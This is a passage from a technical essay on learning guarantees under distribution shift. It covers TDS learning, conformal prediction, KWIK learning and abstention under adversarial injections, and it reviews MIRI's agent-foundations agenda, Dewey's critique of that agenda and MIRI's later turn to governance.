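| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth-step) neurons | Bounded, with a further technical condition | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |

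The result for networks also assumes that the weights and labels are bounded, including the unobserved labels of the data met in use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that some limit on those labels is necessary. For other networks, the computing time grows quickly. For a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons from a general class, the bound on computing time at ε = 0.1 contains a factor of roughly 2^630. A faster algorithm may exist, but nobody has published one.

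TDS learning is provably harder than ordinary learning for some classes, such as the classifiers that mark a convex region. Ordinary learning of these classifiers takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d when the inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions, but Klivans and colleagues proved that every TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

### Why the training distribution still matters

Every result in the table restricts the training inputs but not the new inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed in 2026 that efficient algorithms need some restriction on the training inputs. Without one, refusing whole batches is computationally as hard as refusing single messages.

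The proof converts a batch test into a filter that can refuse single messages. If the test accepts the batch, the filter makes a prediction for every message. If the test rejects the batch, it has detected a difference between old and new mail, so it can tell them apart slightly better than chance. The conversion applies the test to smaller and smaller regions of the input space until each region has passed, contains almost only new mail or contains almost only old mail. The filter refuses messages in the regions with almost only new mail.

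Earlier work had shown that refusing single messages is hard even for linear classifiers if nothing is known about the training distribution. An efficient method would also solve a decades-old open problem in learning theory that most researchers believe is intractable. The new equivalence means that the same is true of batch tests. But the researchers also showed that a learner can handle linear classifiers efficiently, with no assumption about either distribution, if before receiving the batch it can request labels for inputs it chooses.

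When the training distribution is convenient, refusing individual messages now takes much less computing time. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm for this in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. It first trains a filter, then looks for a polynomial condition that new messages with a given predicted label meet far more often than training messages with that label. It refuses the messages that meet the condition and repeats the search. The computing time is polynomial in d for any fixed number of linear classifiers combined by any logical rule, a case that had no earlier guarantee.

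### When no rule in the class is perfect

If no rule labels all the old and new mail correctly, the guarantee again depends on λ, the best joint error from Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The standard form of TDS learning then guarantees a risk in use of at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training risk of any rule in the class. Suppose the best linear filter errs on 5% of mail and nothing shifts. Then λ is 10% (5% on the old mail plus 5% on the new), and the bound is 15% plus ε, more than three times the best filter's error.

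Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term by setting a different target for h. For every rule f in the class, h must satisfy

(disagreement between h and f on new mail) ≤ R_P(f) + ε

This condition, *shift multiaccuracy*, involves no labels from the new setting. Let f* be the rule that achieves λ. By the same reasoning as in the proof of Ben-David and colleagues' bound,

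R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(f*) + R_P(f*) + ε = λ + ε

In the example, the guarantee improves from 15% to 10%, plus ε. Learning to this standard is at least as hard as ordinary agnostic learning. For linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, a wide family of algorithms needs computing time that grows at least as fast as d raised to a multiple of 1/ε.

Stavropoulos also shows that developers can build such a learner from an ordinary agnostic learner and the kind of test that Bun and colleagues studied. Their test compares a sample with a reference distribution using only a fixed class of yes-or-no rules. In their example, doctors record the features of patients with a disease and want to know whether some simple decision tree picks out an over-represented group. The number of samples needed is at most on the order of the VC dimension divided by ε². For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 5%, this bound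 is on the order of 400,000 samples, regardless of the number of features.

None of this reveals λ. In the earlier example of points on a line, the filter that marks everything as legitimate would still meet the multiaccuracy condition with ε at about 2% if all the even points were spam and the filter were always wrong in use.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, works with any model, however complex. It returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that needs only one trained model. For a spam filter and a target of 95%, it could work like this:

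1. Train the filter, and set aside 999 labelled messages that played no part in training.
2. Give each of these messages a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the filter assigned to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new message, return every label whose score would be at most 0.8, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

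If the filter gives a new message a 90% probability of being spam, the set contains only "spam". If the probability is 70%, the set contains both labels, and the operator can treat that as a refusal to predict.

The proof uses only the ranks of 1,000 scores, which are the new message's score for its correct label and the other 999. If the new message is no different in kind from the rest, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so with probability at least 95% it is among the 950 smallest and the set contains the correct label. The guarantee still holds if the filter is poor, but more sets will contain both labels.

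This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 messages is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, and so are messages drawn at random from an archive without replacement, although those draws are not independent.

The 95% is an average over new messages and over possible groups of 999. For any one group, the true figure typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points. The figure can also vary a lot between kinds of message. If 5% of the mail is in Danish, the label sets could be wrong for every Danish message and right for all the other mail. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all the errors are among the other sets. If half the sets contain both labels, up to 10% of the others may be wrong.

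Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how shift affects the guarantee. They used 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections and aimed for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on test data without shift, but only 82.2% of the time on test data that the researchers picked to create a covariate shift.

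They restored it to 90.8% by weighting each score by the density ratio of its input. This requires the true ratio, which they knew because they had created the shift. In practice, developers have to estimate it from unlabelled data. Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. If messages that make up 5% of the calibration set become ten times as common in use, a standard rule of thumb suggests that 1,000 weighted calibration messages carry about as much information as 190 unweighted ones.

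The weighted method also automatically refuses to predict for unfamiliar messages. The calculation gives the new message a weight too and treats its unknown score as infinite. In the 95% example, once a message is more than about 53 times as common in use as in training, its own weight exceeds 5% of the total. The threshold then becomes infinite, so the prediction set contains every label.

Other extensions relax different assumptions. *JAWS* (2022) describes a method by Barber and others that uses fixed weights and allows unknown departures from exchangeability, but the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on the departure. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses shifts that depend on the training data, which can happen when people use a model's predictions to choose the next inputs. The coverage guarantee under these shifts still holds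 only on average.

### When one error is too many

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered conformal prediction as a way to recognise when training data do not settle an answer. They objected that its exchangeability assumption is "only slightly weaker" than the i.i.d. assumption, and that being right 95% of the time is not enough where a single error could be highly undesirable. They wanted guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

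Developers can choose a stricter target than 95%, but they need more labelled data to get useful answers. For an error rate of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 calibration messages. With fewer messages, the required rank lies beyond the end of the list and every set contains every label. The number of messages needed grows in the same way as the number of clean tests in the first section, and no amount of data brings the permitted error rate to zero.

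The objection applies equally to Rejectron and TDS learning, since both permit a share ε of errors. It is strongest when an adversary needs only one success. But Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 proof that a learner that must never err and must rarely refuse can need an exponential number of examples, even when the correct rule is a rectangle and the distribution does not shift.

A learner can always avoid errors by refusing every input, but then it is useless. The definitions in this section rule that out only for inputs like those in training. A TDS learner only has to accept when the new distribution is identical to the old one, so it may refuse every batch that has shifted even slightly. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues also cover a *tolerant* version, which must accept when the two distributions are close. Refusal also requires a safe alternative. A mail server can hold a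 message for a person to read, but a car on a motorway has to keep making decisions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to sequences of actions learned from demonstrations, where the learner may have to stop partway through a task.

The larger obstacle is that deployed models fall far outside the tractable classes. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, Rejectron's bound reaches 10% only with about nine trillion labelled examples and a batch of the same size. Developers could instead apply these methods to a small classifier that takes its inputs from a large network. The computation might then be feasible, but the guarantee would assume that the correct rule is a simple function of the network's features, both in training and in use. Developers cannot check this assumption for the new setting without labels from it.

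## MIRI's case that safety needs formal understanding

None of the guarantees described so far covers a large model in the open-ended situations where people use it. Before such models existed, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that the designers of a system more intelligent than people would need a formal understanding of why it should behave well. The argument comes from a research agenda that they wrote at MIRI, and it runs as follows:

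1. A system with general intelligence at or above the human level will meet situations that its programmers never envisaged, and may find plans that they could not have imagined.
2. Tests show how the system behaves in test settings. To conclude anything about other settings, the programmers need a reason to think that the good behaviour will carry over.
3. Without a theory, their only reason is intuition.
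4. A mistake by such a system could be catastrophic, so even extensive testing combined with intuition is not enough.
5. The programmers therefore need a precise account of the problem that the system has to solve, and an account of why this particular system should solve it.
6. The account of the system must wait until such systems exist, but researchers can already work on the account of the problem.
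7. Engineers sometimes build things before anyone has the theory, so the theory may come too late unless people work on it deliberately.

To illustrate the danger, Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. An evolutionary search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its solution used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the board's seemingly relevant features. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers, a distribution shift that nobody had thought to test.

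The same example shows a limit of the proposed remedy. A proof about the circuit would start from a model of the board, and if that model left out radio waves, the proof would not account for the circuit's use of them either. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly made realistic models of the world one of their research topics.

The ambiguity argument and the CoinRun experiments support the claim that we can't infer anything about new situations from good test results without some further reason. It is less clear that a theory of intelligence is the only alternative to intuition. The density-ratio inequality, a verifier's certificate and Rejectron's guarantee all give formal reasons to expect good behaviour beyond the tests, and none of them depends on such a theory. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial, but left it out of their agenda because many researchers were already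 working on it. They wanted to address a different problem, which was that nobody could state precisely what it means for an agent to do well when it learns about the real world and acts in it.

### The chess analogy

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain what an account of the problem would provide. A rule for recognising checkmate defines winning, but it does not help a programmer think about how to choose a move. For that, programmers needed the idea of a tree of possible continuations, and of backtracking, which calculates the value of a position from the values of the positions that can follow it. Let V(s) be the value of position s for the player about to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is not over, then

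V(s) = max over legal moves m of [ −V(s after m) ]

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. No computer can calculate V from the opening position, because 30 legal moves in each position and 80 moves in a game give 30^80 continuations, or about 10^118. But the formula defines the quantity that a practical chess program has to estimate. Programmers can then ask how close a rule of thumb, such as counting the pieces, comes to V, and check the answer in endings short enough to calculate in full.

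This way of seeing chess was not obvious in advance. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay comparing the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon described the idealised solution to chess in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Shannon gave computer chess.

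The attacks on KataGo show that a formal account of the problem is not enough to guarantee a system's behaviour. The same formula defines perfect play in Go, so KataGo's developers already had what Shannon supplied for chess. Yet KataGo still estimated a high chance of winning in games it was about to lose. Those estimates were wrong by the formula's standard, but the formula doesn't limit how often or how badly KataGo's estimates go wrong. Setting such a limit would have required the other half of the understanding, an account of why this network's estimates come close to V.

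### Ideal reasoning and statistical guarantees

MIRI published a second agenda in 2016 that is easy to confuse with its 2014 agenda. MIRI's research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, lists both and labels the earlier one "high reliability focus" and the later one "error tolerance focus".

*Highly reliable agent design* (HRAD) was the largest part of the 2014 agenda. Its aim was a theory of how an agent should ideally form beliefs and make decisions in pursuit of a goal. One starting point was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of an ideal predictor, which receives a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. The predictor considers every computer program that might be producing the bits and gives more weight to simpler programs. The theory places the predictor outside the environment it observes, but a real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it has to predict. Soares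 and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds such a system should consider and how much weight each deserves.

HRAD also covered decision theory and how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to prove, a problem MIRI later addressed with logical induction. Another topic was how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. If the agent could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be more intelligent, so the agent has to rely on general reasoning about it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult because a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that uses such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor with the same system reasons soundly.

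The 2016 agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, started from machine learning. Where a small mistake could have catastrophic results, they considered it indispensable to have a guarantee that the system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also wanted methods that would still work for much more capable systems, and rejected any that would work only if the system failed to discover some fact or strategy.

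Their first problem was *inductive ambiguity identification*, detecting when the training data do not settle the answer and then asking a person. They illustrate it with a parable about a network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to classify the photographs by brightness. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told them of a similar case in his laboratory. His group had prepared microscope slides for different bugs on different days, so a classifier could identify the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles on the slides. Taylor and colleagues then add an adversary to the tank story. If the Soviet army learns of the network and disguises its tanks, guarantees that assume similar training and test data no longer hold.

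They wrote that the technical challenge was "the same" as in the problem Amodei, Olah and colleagues had called robustness to distributional change. Their own name for the problem, and the problem itself, come from the 2014 agenda's section on learning human values, which was separate from HRAD. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a training set labels happy people as good. The simplest generalisation might be that people value human-shaped objects that imitate happiness, so the system would need to notice the ambiguity and ask.

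The 2016 programme therefore bears directly on bounds, because it asks for a stated property of a learned system under stated assumptions. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk about the agenda from 2016, Taylor proposed one such assumption. Suppose a system starts with a probability b(f) for each possible labelling rule f, and that t(f) is the probability it ought to have started with. The *grain of truth* assumption requires that, for some number k and every rule f,

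b(f) ≥ t(f) / k

If losses are never negative, it follows that

Σ t(f) · loss(f) ≤ k · Σ b(f) · loss(f)

This is the density-ratio inequality applied to rules instead of situations. If a system's own probabilities imply one serious mistake in a million, and k is 1,000, the correct probabilities imply at most one in a thousand. Like the density ratio W, k cannot be determined from the data. Taylor reported that initial results were promising for some kinds of learning but the research was unfinished.

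HRAD is less directly relevant to bounds. A theorem about an ideal reasoner applies to a working system only if someone proves that the system comes close enough to the ideal in the situations it will meet. The talk describes the agent foundations problems as independent of how an AI system is built, so the theory is general but contains nothing about the weights of a particular network.

### Dewey's critique of HRAD

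In *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey (2017) assessed this work (HRAD) for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI and where he led the work on technical AI safety. He and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down MIRI's reasons for this work in detail, then settled on a simple version. In that version, designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.

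Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% probability that HRAD would significantly help researchers build safe advanced systems, even if it became highly mature and people did little other research on the problem. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%. Both estimates are conditional on HRAD maturing, so the probability that it would both mature and help was lower.

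One reason was that Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest existing work was Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of it to agents that act as well as predict. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker argument for HRAD than MIRI's.

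Dewey also thought that HRAD's ideal methods might take too much computation to use directly. Engineers would then have to approximate them, and the approximations might lose most of the properties that made the ideal methods attractive. He had gathered no evidence for this, but the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is an example. Developers usually have to approximate its divergence term, and if their estimate is too low, the bound they calculate may be false.

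His other evidence came from AI researchers, few of whom strongly supported HRAD. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, as well as its own technical advisers, to review five HRAD papers. Some reviewers found one paper novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that HRAD had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical work. Dewey acknowledged a possible counterexample to this kind of evidence. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

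The fall from 20% to 10% reflects Dewey's preference for an alternative, in which developers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system should also act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations. It still has to recognise which situations are unfamiliar, so distribution shift remains a problem. Dewey left open whether researchers could make machine learning robust enough for high confidence. He still wanted HRAD to receive some support because so few others would fund it, and he considered MIRI's size at the time about right.

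### Replies from MIRI and other commenters

Soares, commenting on Dewey's essay, called Dewey's version of the case decent but restated the part about minor mistakes. He argued that early design choices that look small can later make the system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security holes decades later.

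Soares argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. He pointed to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better precedents for useful theory. Their work shows that basic theory can shape engineering, but none of it completely describes an AI system, so it supports a more modest hope than the one Dewey was criticising.

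Soares did not expect software for advanced AI to be "literally proven-safe". Dewey wrote that every approach he knew, including HRAD, would fall well short of the certainty of a proof, although successful HRAD might allow formal arguments for parts of the case for safety.

One commenter compared HRAD to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what a system will eventually do. Programs in which several processes change the same data often fail because the processes overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets engineers state a requirement, such as that every process that requests a resource eventually gets it, and then check a design against it. This is a better precedent for HRAD than AIXI, because it shows that a formal account can catch real design errors even when it leaves out things like speed and appearance. But people write those programs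 step by step, unlike trained networks. Verifiers can check a trained network only for properties that someone can express in terms of its inputs and outputs, and nobody has expressed sound reasoning in that form.

Paul Christiano, whose writing had shaped Dewey's preferred alternative, argued that Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning. MIRI would have to solve these problems too, so he suggested concentrating on the problems both approaches share. This is a serious objection to the idea that a theory of ideal reasoning comes first, because an ideal predictor can also have several programs that fit all past data but disagree about a new situation.

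Other commenters questioned Dewey's evidence. One suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Another pointed out that all four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. But Christiano, one of the four, had worked on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning.

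Part of the disagreement is about whether weaker systems will fail first in ways that warn researchers. Dewey expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some informative failures would appear in weaker systems, and researchers could then turn to HRAD. He conceded that other failures might appear only in very capable systems. One commenter concluded that HRAD is more valuable if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because designers may then get only one attempt, than if they can test and correct systems along the way.

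### Four arguments for HRAD

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that HRAD's supporters had made several different arguments, often without saying which one they meant. They distinguished four:

| Argument | What HRAD should provide | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge useful for safety, with no claim that HRAD matters most | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
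| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, without which safety is hopeless | Other research also clears up confusion, and imprecise concepts may be too remote from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may not help with real systems |
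| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any advanced system will act | The same objections apply, and the goal is more ambitious |

Only the last two arguments, precise specification and prediction, would lead to bounds on behaviour. A theory for precise specification would cover systems built according to it, but not necessarily a neural network trained in the usual way. A theory for prediction would cover that network too. According to Rice and Manheim, no MIRI researcher seems to have made the prediction argument, though John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, was working towards such a theory. They read Dewey as attacking the claim that an exact theory would help with real systems, which is an objection to both arguments.

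MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim cite Soares's reply to Dewey that HRAD should help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, without a simple link between each research problem and a particular failure. They also cite Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. So the argument with the most support inside MIRI is that the research would produce better concepts, which might help someone state a bound but would not guarantee one.

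### How MIRI's priorities changed

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that agent foundations had been a main focus from 2013 and that its primary focus in 2017–2020 had shifted to a new, "engineering-heavy" set of research directions. In a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum in November 2023, MIRI's chief executive still described the organisation's focus as the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe (Bourgon, 2023). The January update put policy and communications first.

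MIRI's reason was lack of time. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI explained that it had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Its May 2024 communications strategy aimed to persuade major powers to shut that development down worldwide. At the end of June 2024, the agent foundations team left MIRI to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results soon enough. In December, MIRI (2024) judged that the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some alignment research.

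MIRI did not withdraw its 2014 argument in these statements. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that engineers might build very capable systems before anyone had the theory, and MIRI came to believe that this was happening. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser discussion, one employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That influence is a success by the standard of deconfusion, but it does not show whether the ideas can support a bound.

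MIRI's research now mainly concerns governance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from its Technical Governance Team, compares possible courses for AI development and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an internationally coordinated halt. In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research. By June 2026 the team had six new papers accepted for a workshop on technical AI governance, and MIRI's writers were publishing daily news and commentary on AI (*Announcing*, 2026). MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 include memos on whether people could switch off a rogue AI agent and on China's willingness to negotiate. MIRI wants the halt to last until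 the world finds "some realistic path forward", which would postpone the technical problem of 2014 and leave it for others to solve.

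## Learners that ask when the answer is not settled

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of no significant mistakes, and cited *KWIK learning* as an existing framework that offered something similar. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined it as learning in which the learner may decline to answer but must not answer wrongly.

A KWIK learner starts with a hypothesis class that contains the correct rule. At each step it receives an input and either answers or asks. If it asks, it receives the correct output. One wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. There must also be a limit on the total number of questions. An adversary may choose both the correct rule and every input, so the guarantee doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption or a limit on the density ratio.

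### Asking until the remaining rules agree

For a finite class of N hypotheses and answers without noise, Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm:

1. Keep a list of all hypotheses that fit every answer received so far.
2. For each new input, work out the output of every hypothesis on the list.
3. If the outputs are all the same, give that output.
4. If they differ, ask, and cross out every hypothesis that was wrong about this input.

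The correct rule is never wrong, so it always stays on the list. When all the hypotheses on the list agree, their answer is therefore right. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each question the learner asks removes at least one hypothesis. The list starts with N hypotheses and always keeps the correct one, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions and makes no errors, with δ equal to zero.

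Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too, and the owner wants to predict fights from who is there. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 379 questions. Learning the outcome for each group separately could take 2^20 questions, or about a million.

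The learner may need to ask a question at any time, so someone has to remain available to answer. If no group in the first 100,000 evenings distinguishes two of the pairs, the deciding question may come on the next evening. An *active learner* can ask such questions earlier by choosing which examples a person should label. But Taylor and colleagues note that guarantees for active learning usually assume either a very simple hypothesis class or test examples drawn i.i.d. from a distribution that the learner can sample during training.

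A KWIK learner must never be wrong, so it may have to ask many questions. A learner that is allowed mistakes can follow the majority of the hypotheses on its list, and each mistake then removes at least half of them. With a million hypotheses, it makes at most 19 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need 999,999 questions for the same number of hypotheses. This can happen if each hypothesis marks just one message as spam, and a different message for each hypothesis, because every answer of "legitimate" then removes only one hypothesis. For rules that require a certain combination of 60 yes-or-no features, Li and colleagues compare at most 61 mistakes with a number of questions that can be on the order of 2^30, about a billion.

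Learners need even more questions when the answers are noisy. Suppose office staff disagree about one kind of message, and the learner has to estimate the share who would call it spam to within 5 percentage points, with δ at 5%. Li and colleagues' method needs 738 questions for this one estimate. If the correct rule is a weighted sum of d inputs, d exact answers are enough, but with noisy answers the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. For 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that limit is 10 billion questions, leaving out constants and logarithms, compared with 100 questions when the answers are exact.

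### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues apply KWIK to their tank parable, in which every training photograph shows either a Soviet tank in sunshine or an American tank under cloud. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses, "tank type" and "brightness", which both fit these photographs. When a picture of an American tank in sunshine arrives, "tank type" gives the answer "American" and "brightness" gives "Soviet", so the learner asks. A person labels the picture as American, which rules out "brightness". The learner has asked one question, which is the N − 1 limit for two hypotheses.

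Now suppose the army wants to know who operates a tank, which its markings show. Every tank in the training photographs carried the markings of the country that built it, so classifying tanks by their markings also fits the photographs, but this third rule is not in the learner's class. A captured Soviet tank with American markings appears in sunshine. Both hypotheses in the class give "Soviet", so the learner wrongly answers "Soviet" without asking.

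If the same tank appears on a cloudy day instead, the hypotheses disagree and the learner asks. The correct label is "American", which removes "tank type" and leaves "brightness". The learner then classifies every photograph by the weather and never asks again.

Agreement among the hypotheses proves that an answer is correct only if realizability holds. Without it, agreement shows only that the designers' hypotheses share an answer. A learner choosing between two labels also cannot detect that all its hypotheses are wrong. It asks only when they disagree, so at least one of them matches whatever the person replies, and the list of remaining hypotheses never becomes empty.

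Designers can add more hypotheses, and each one adds at most one question. But for a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the limit of N − 1 questions has about 4.8 billion digits. If the class contains every possible labelling, some hypotheses disagree about each new input, so the learner has to ask about every input. Bayesian methods have a similar difficulty. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Bayesian classifier could become uncertain about the American tank in sunlight if it had a variable for the relevance of light, but that ensuring it has the right variables is hard in practice.

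Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed realizability by allowing even the best hypothesis to be somewhat wrong. They found that this can make learning substantially slower, even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of questions needed to learn a linear rule may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If it doubled with each input, a rule with 100 inputs would take about 10^30 questions, compared with 100 when some linear rule is exactly right.

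### When an adversary inserts inputs

Even with realizability, a KWIK learner may have to keep asking indefinitely. Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, and every message that scores above an unknown threshold is spam. The learner cannot classify a message that scores between the highest-scoring known legitimate message and the lowest-scoring known spam, because the threshold could be on either side of its score. An adversary can keep sending messages that score in this gap, and the learner has to ask about each one.

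Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a less hostile setting. Genuine messages come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of others among them. The learner has to answer or abstain on each message as it arrives, without knowing whether it is genuine, and then sees the correct label. Rejectron, by contrast, starts with clean training data and can examine a whole batch. Two kinds of error count here:

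- mistakes, which are wrong answers on any message, genuine or inserted;
- false refusals, which are abstentions on genuine messages.

Abstaining on an inserted message costs nothing.

If the learner knows the distribution of genuine messages, it can do very well. Goel and colleagues' algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows as d² log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of messages. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced this to d log T. Their algorithm is easiest to follow for the threshold filter, where d is 1. Let ρ be the probability that a genuine message falls in the gap, let β be a number that the designer chooses, and measure the learner's uncertainty as 1 + βρ. For each message, the learner does the following:

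1. If the message is outside the gap, answer, since all the remaining thresholds agree.
2. If it is inside, calculate how much uncertainty would remain if the message were spam, and how much if it were legitimate.
3. If both values exceed three quarters of the current uncertainty, abstain.
4. Otherwise, give the label that would leave more uncertainty.

When the learner makes a mistake, the other label was correct, so the uncertainty falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. It starts at 1 + β or below and never drops below 1, so

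mistakes ≤ ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

To bound the false refusals, note that a message inside the gap splits it into two parts, whose probabilities add up to at most ρ. The two values in step 2 therefore add up to at most 2 + βρ. The learner abstains only if both exceed ¾(1 + βρ), which requires

2 + βρ > 1.5 · (1 + βρ), and hence ρ < 1/β

So the learner answers while the gap is wide, when it would learn a lot from a mistake, and abstains only once the gap is so narrow that genuine messages rarely fall in it. For a million messages and β = 1,000,000, it makes at most 48 mistakes and at most one false refusal on average. For a class of VC dimension d, Blanchard and colleagues' limits are 48d mistakes and two false refusals.

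Operators rarely know the distribution of genuine messages, and their record of past messages includes the adversary's. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the total number of mistakes and false refusals must then grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1.

Their construction for 10,000 messages divides the stream into 100 blocks of 100. Each block has its own 100 kinds of message, and exactly one kind is spam. One block, picked at random, is genuine and the adversary supplies the other 99, but the learner can't tell which one is genuine. If it abstains on a message, there is a 1% chance that the message was genuine. If it answers before the block's spam has appeared, there is about a 1% chance that the answer is wrong. An abstention on a genuine message counts as an error, so each message adds about 0.01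 expected errors whether the learner answers or abstains. The total is on the order of 100, the square root of 10,000. Blocks in which the spam appears early lower this total by a constant factor.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first algorithm for all classes of finite VC dimension, against an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance. Both kinds of error grew roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then found an algorithm that, against such an adversary, keeps mistakes to the order of T^α and false refusals to the order of d · T^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The product of the two numbers is about d · T, so ten times fewer mistakes means ten times more false refusals. The proof assumes only that the genuine messages are exchangeable, as in conformal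 prediction.

For a million messages and d = 1, knowing the distribution lowers the upper bound on mistakes from about 6,900, with α at one half, to 48. The lower bound has a small constant and guarantees only about one error over the same million messages, so it describes the rate of growth better than the actual number of errors.

The known limits are much weaker against an adversary that reacts to the learner's answers. For linear classifiers with p inputs and T messages, they include an extra term that grows as p⁵(log T)⁵. With two inputs and a million messages, this term is about 16 million before any constants, more than the number of messages, so the limit is uninformative. Computing time is also an obstacle, because the algorithm for unknown distributions adds up contributions from sets of up to d past messages. For d = 10 and a million messages, checking these sets directly would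 mean going through more than 10^53 of them.

### Traps and the "Heaven or Hell" problem

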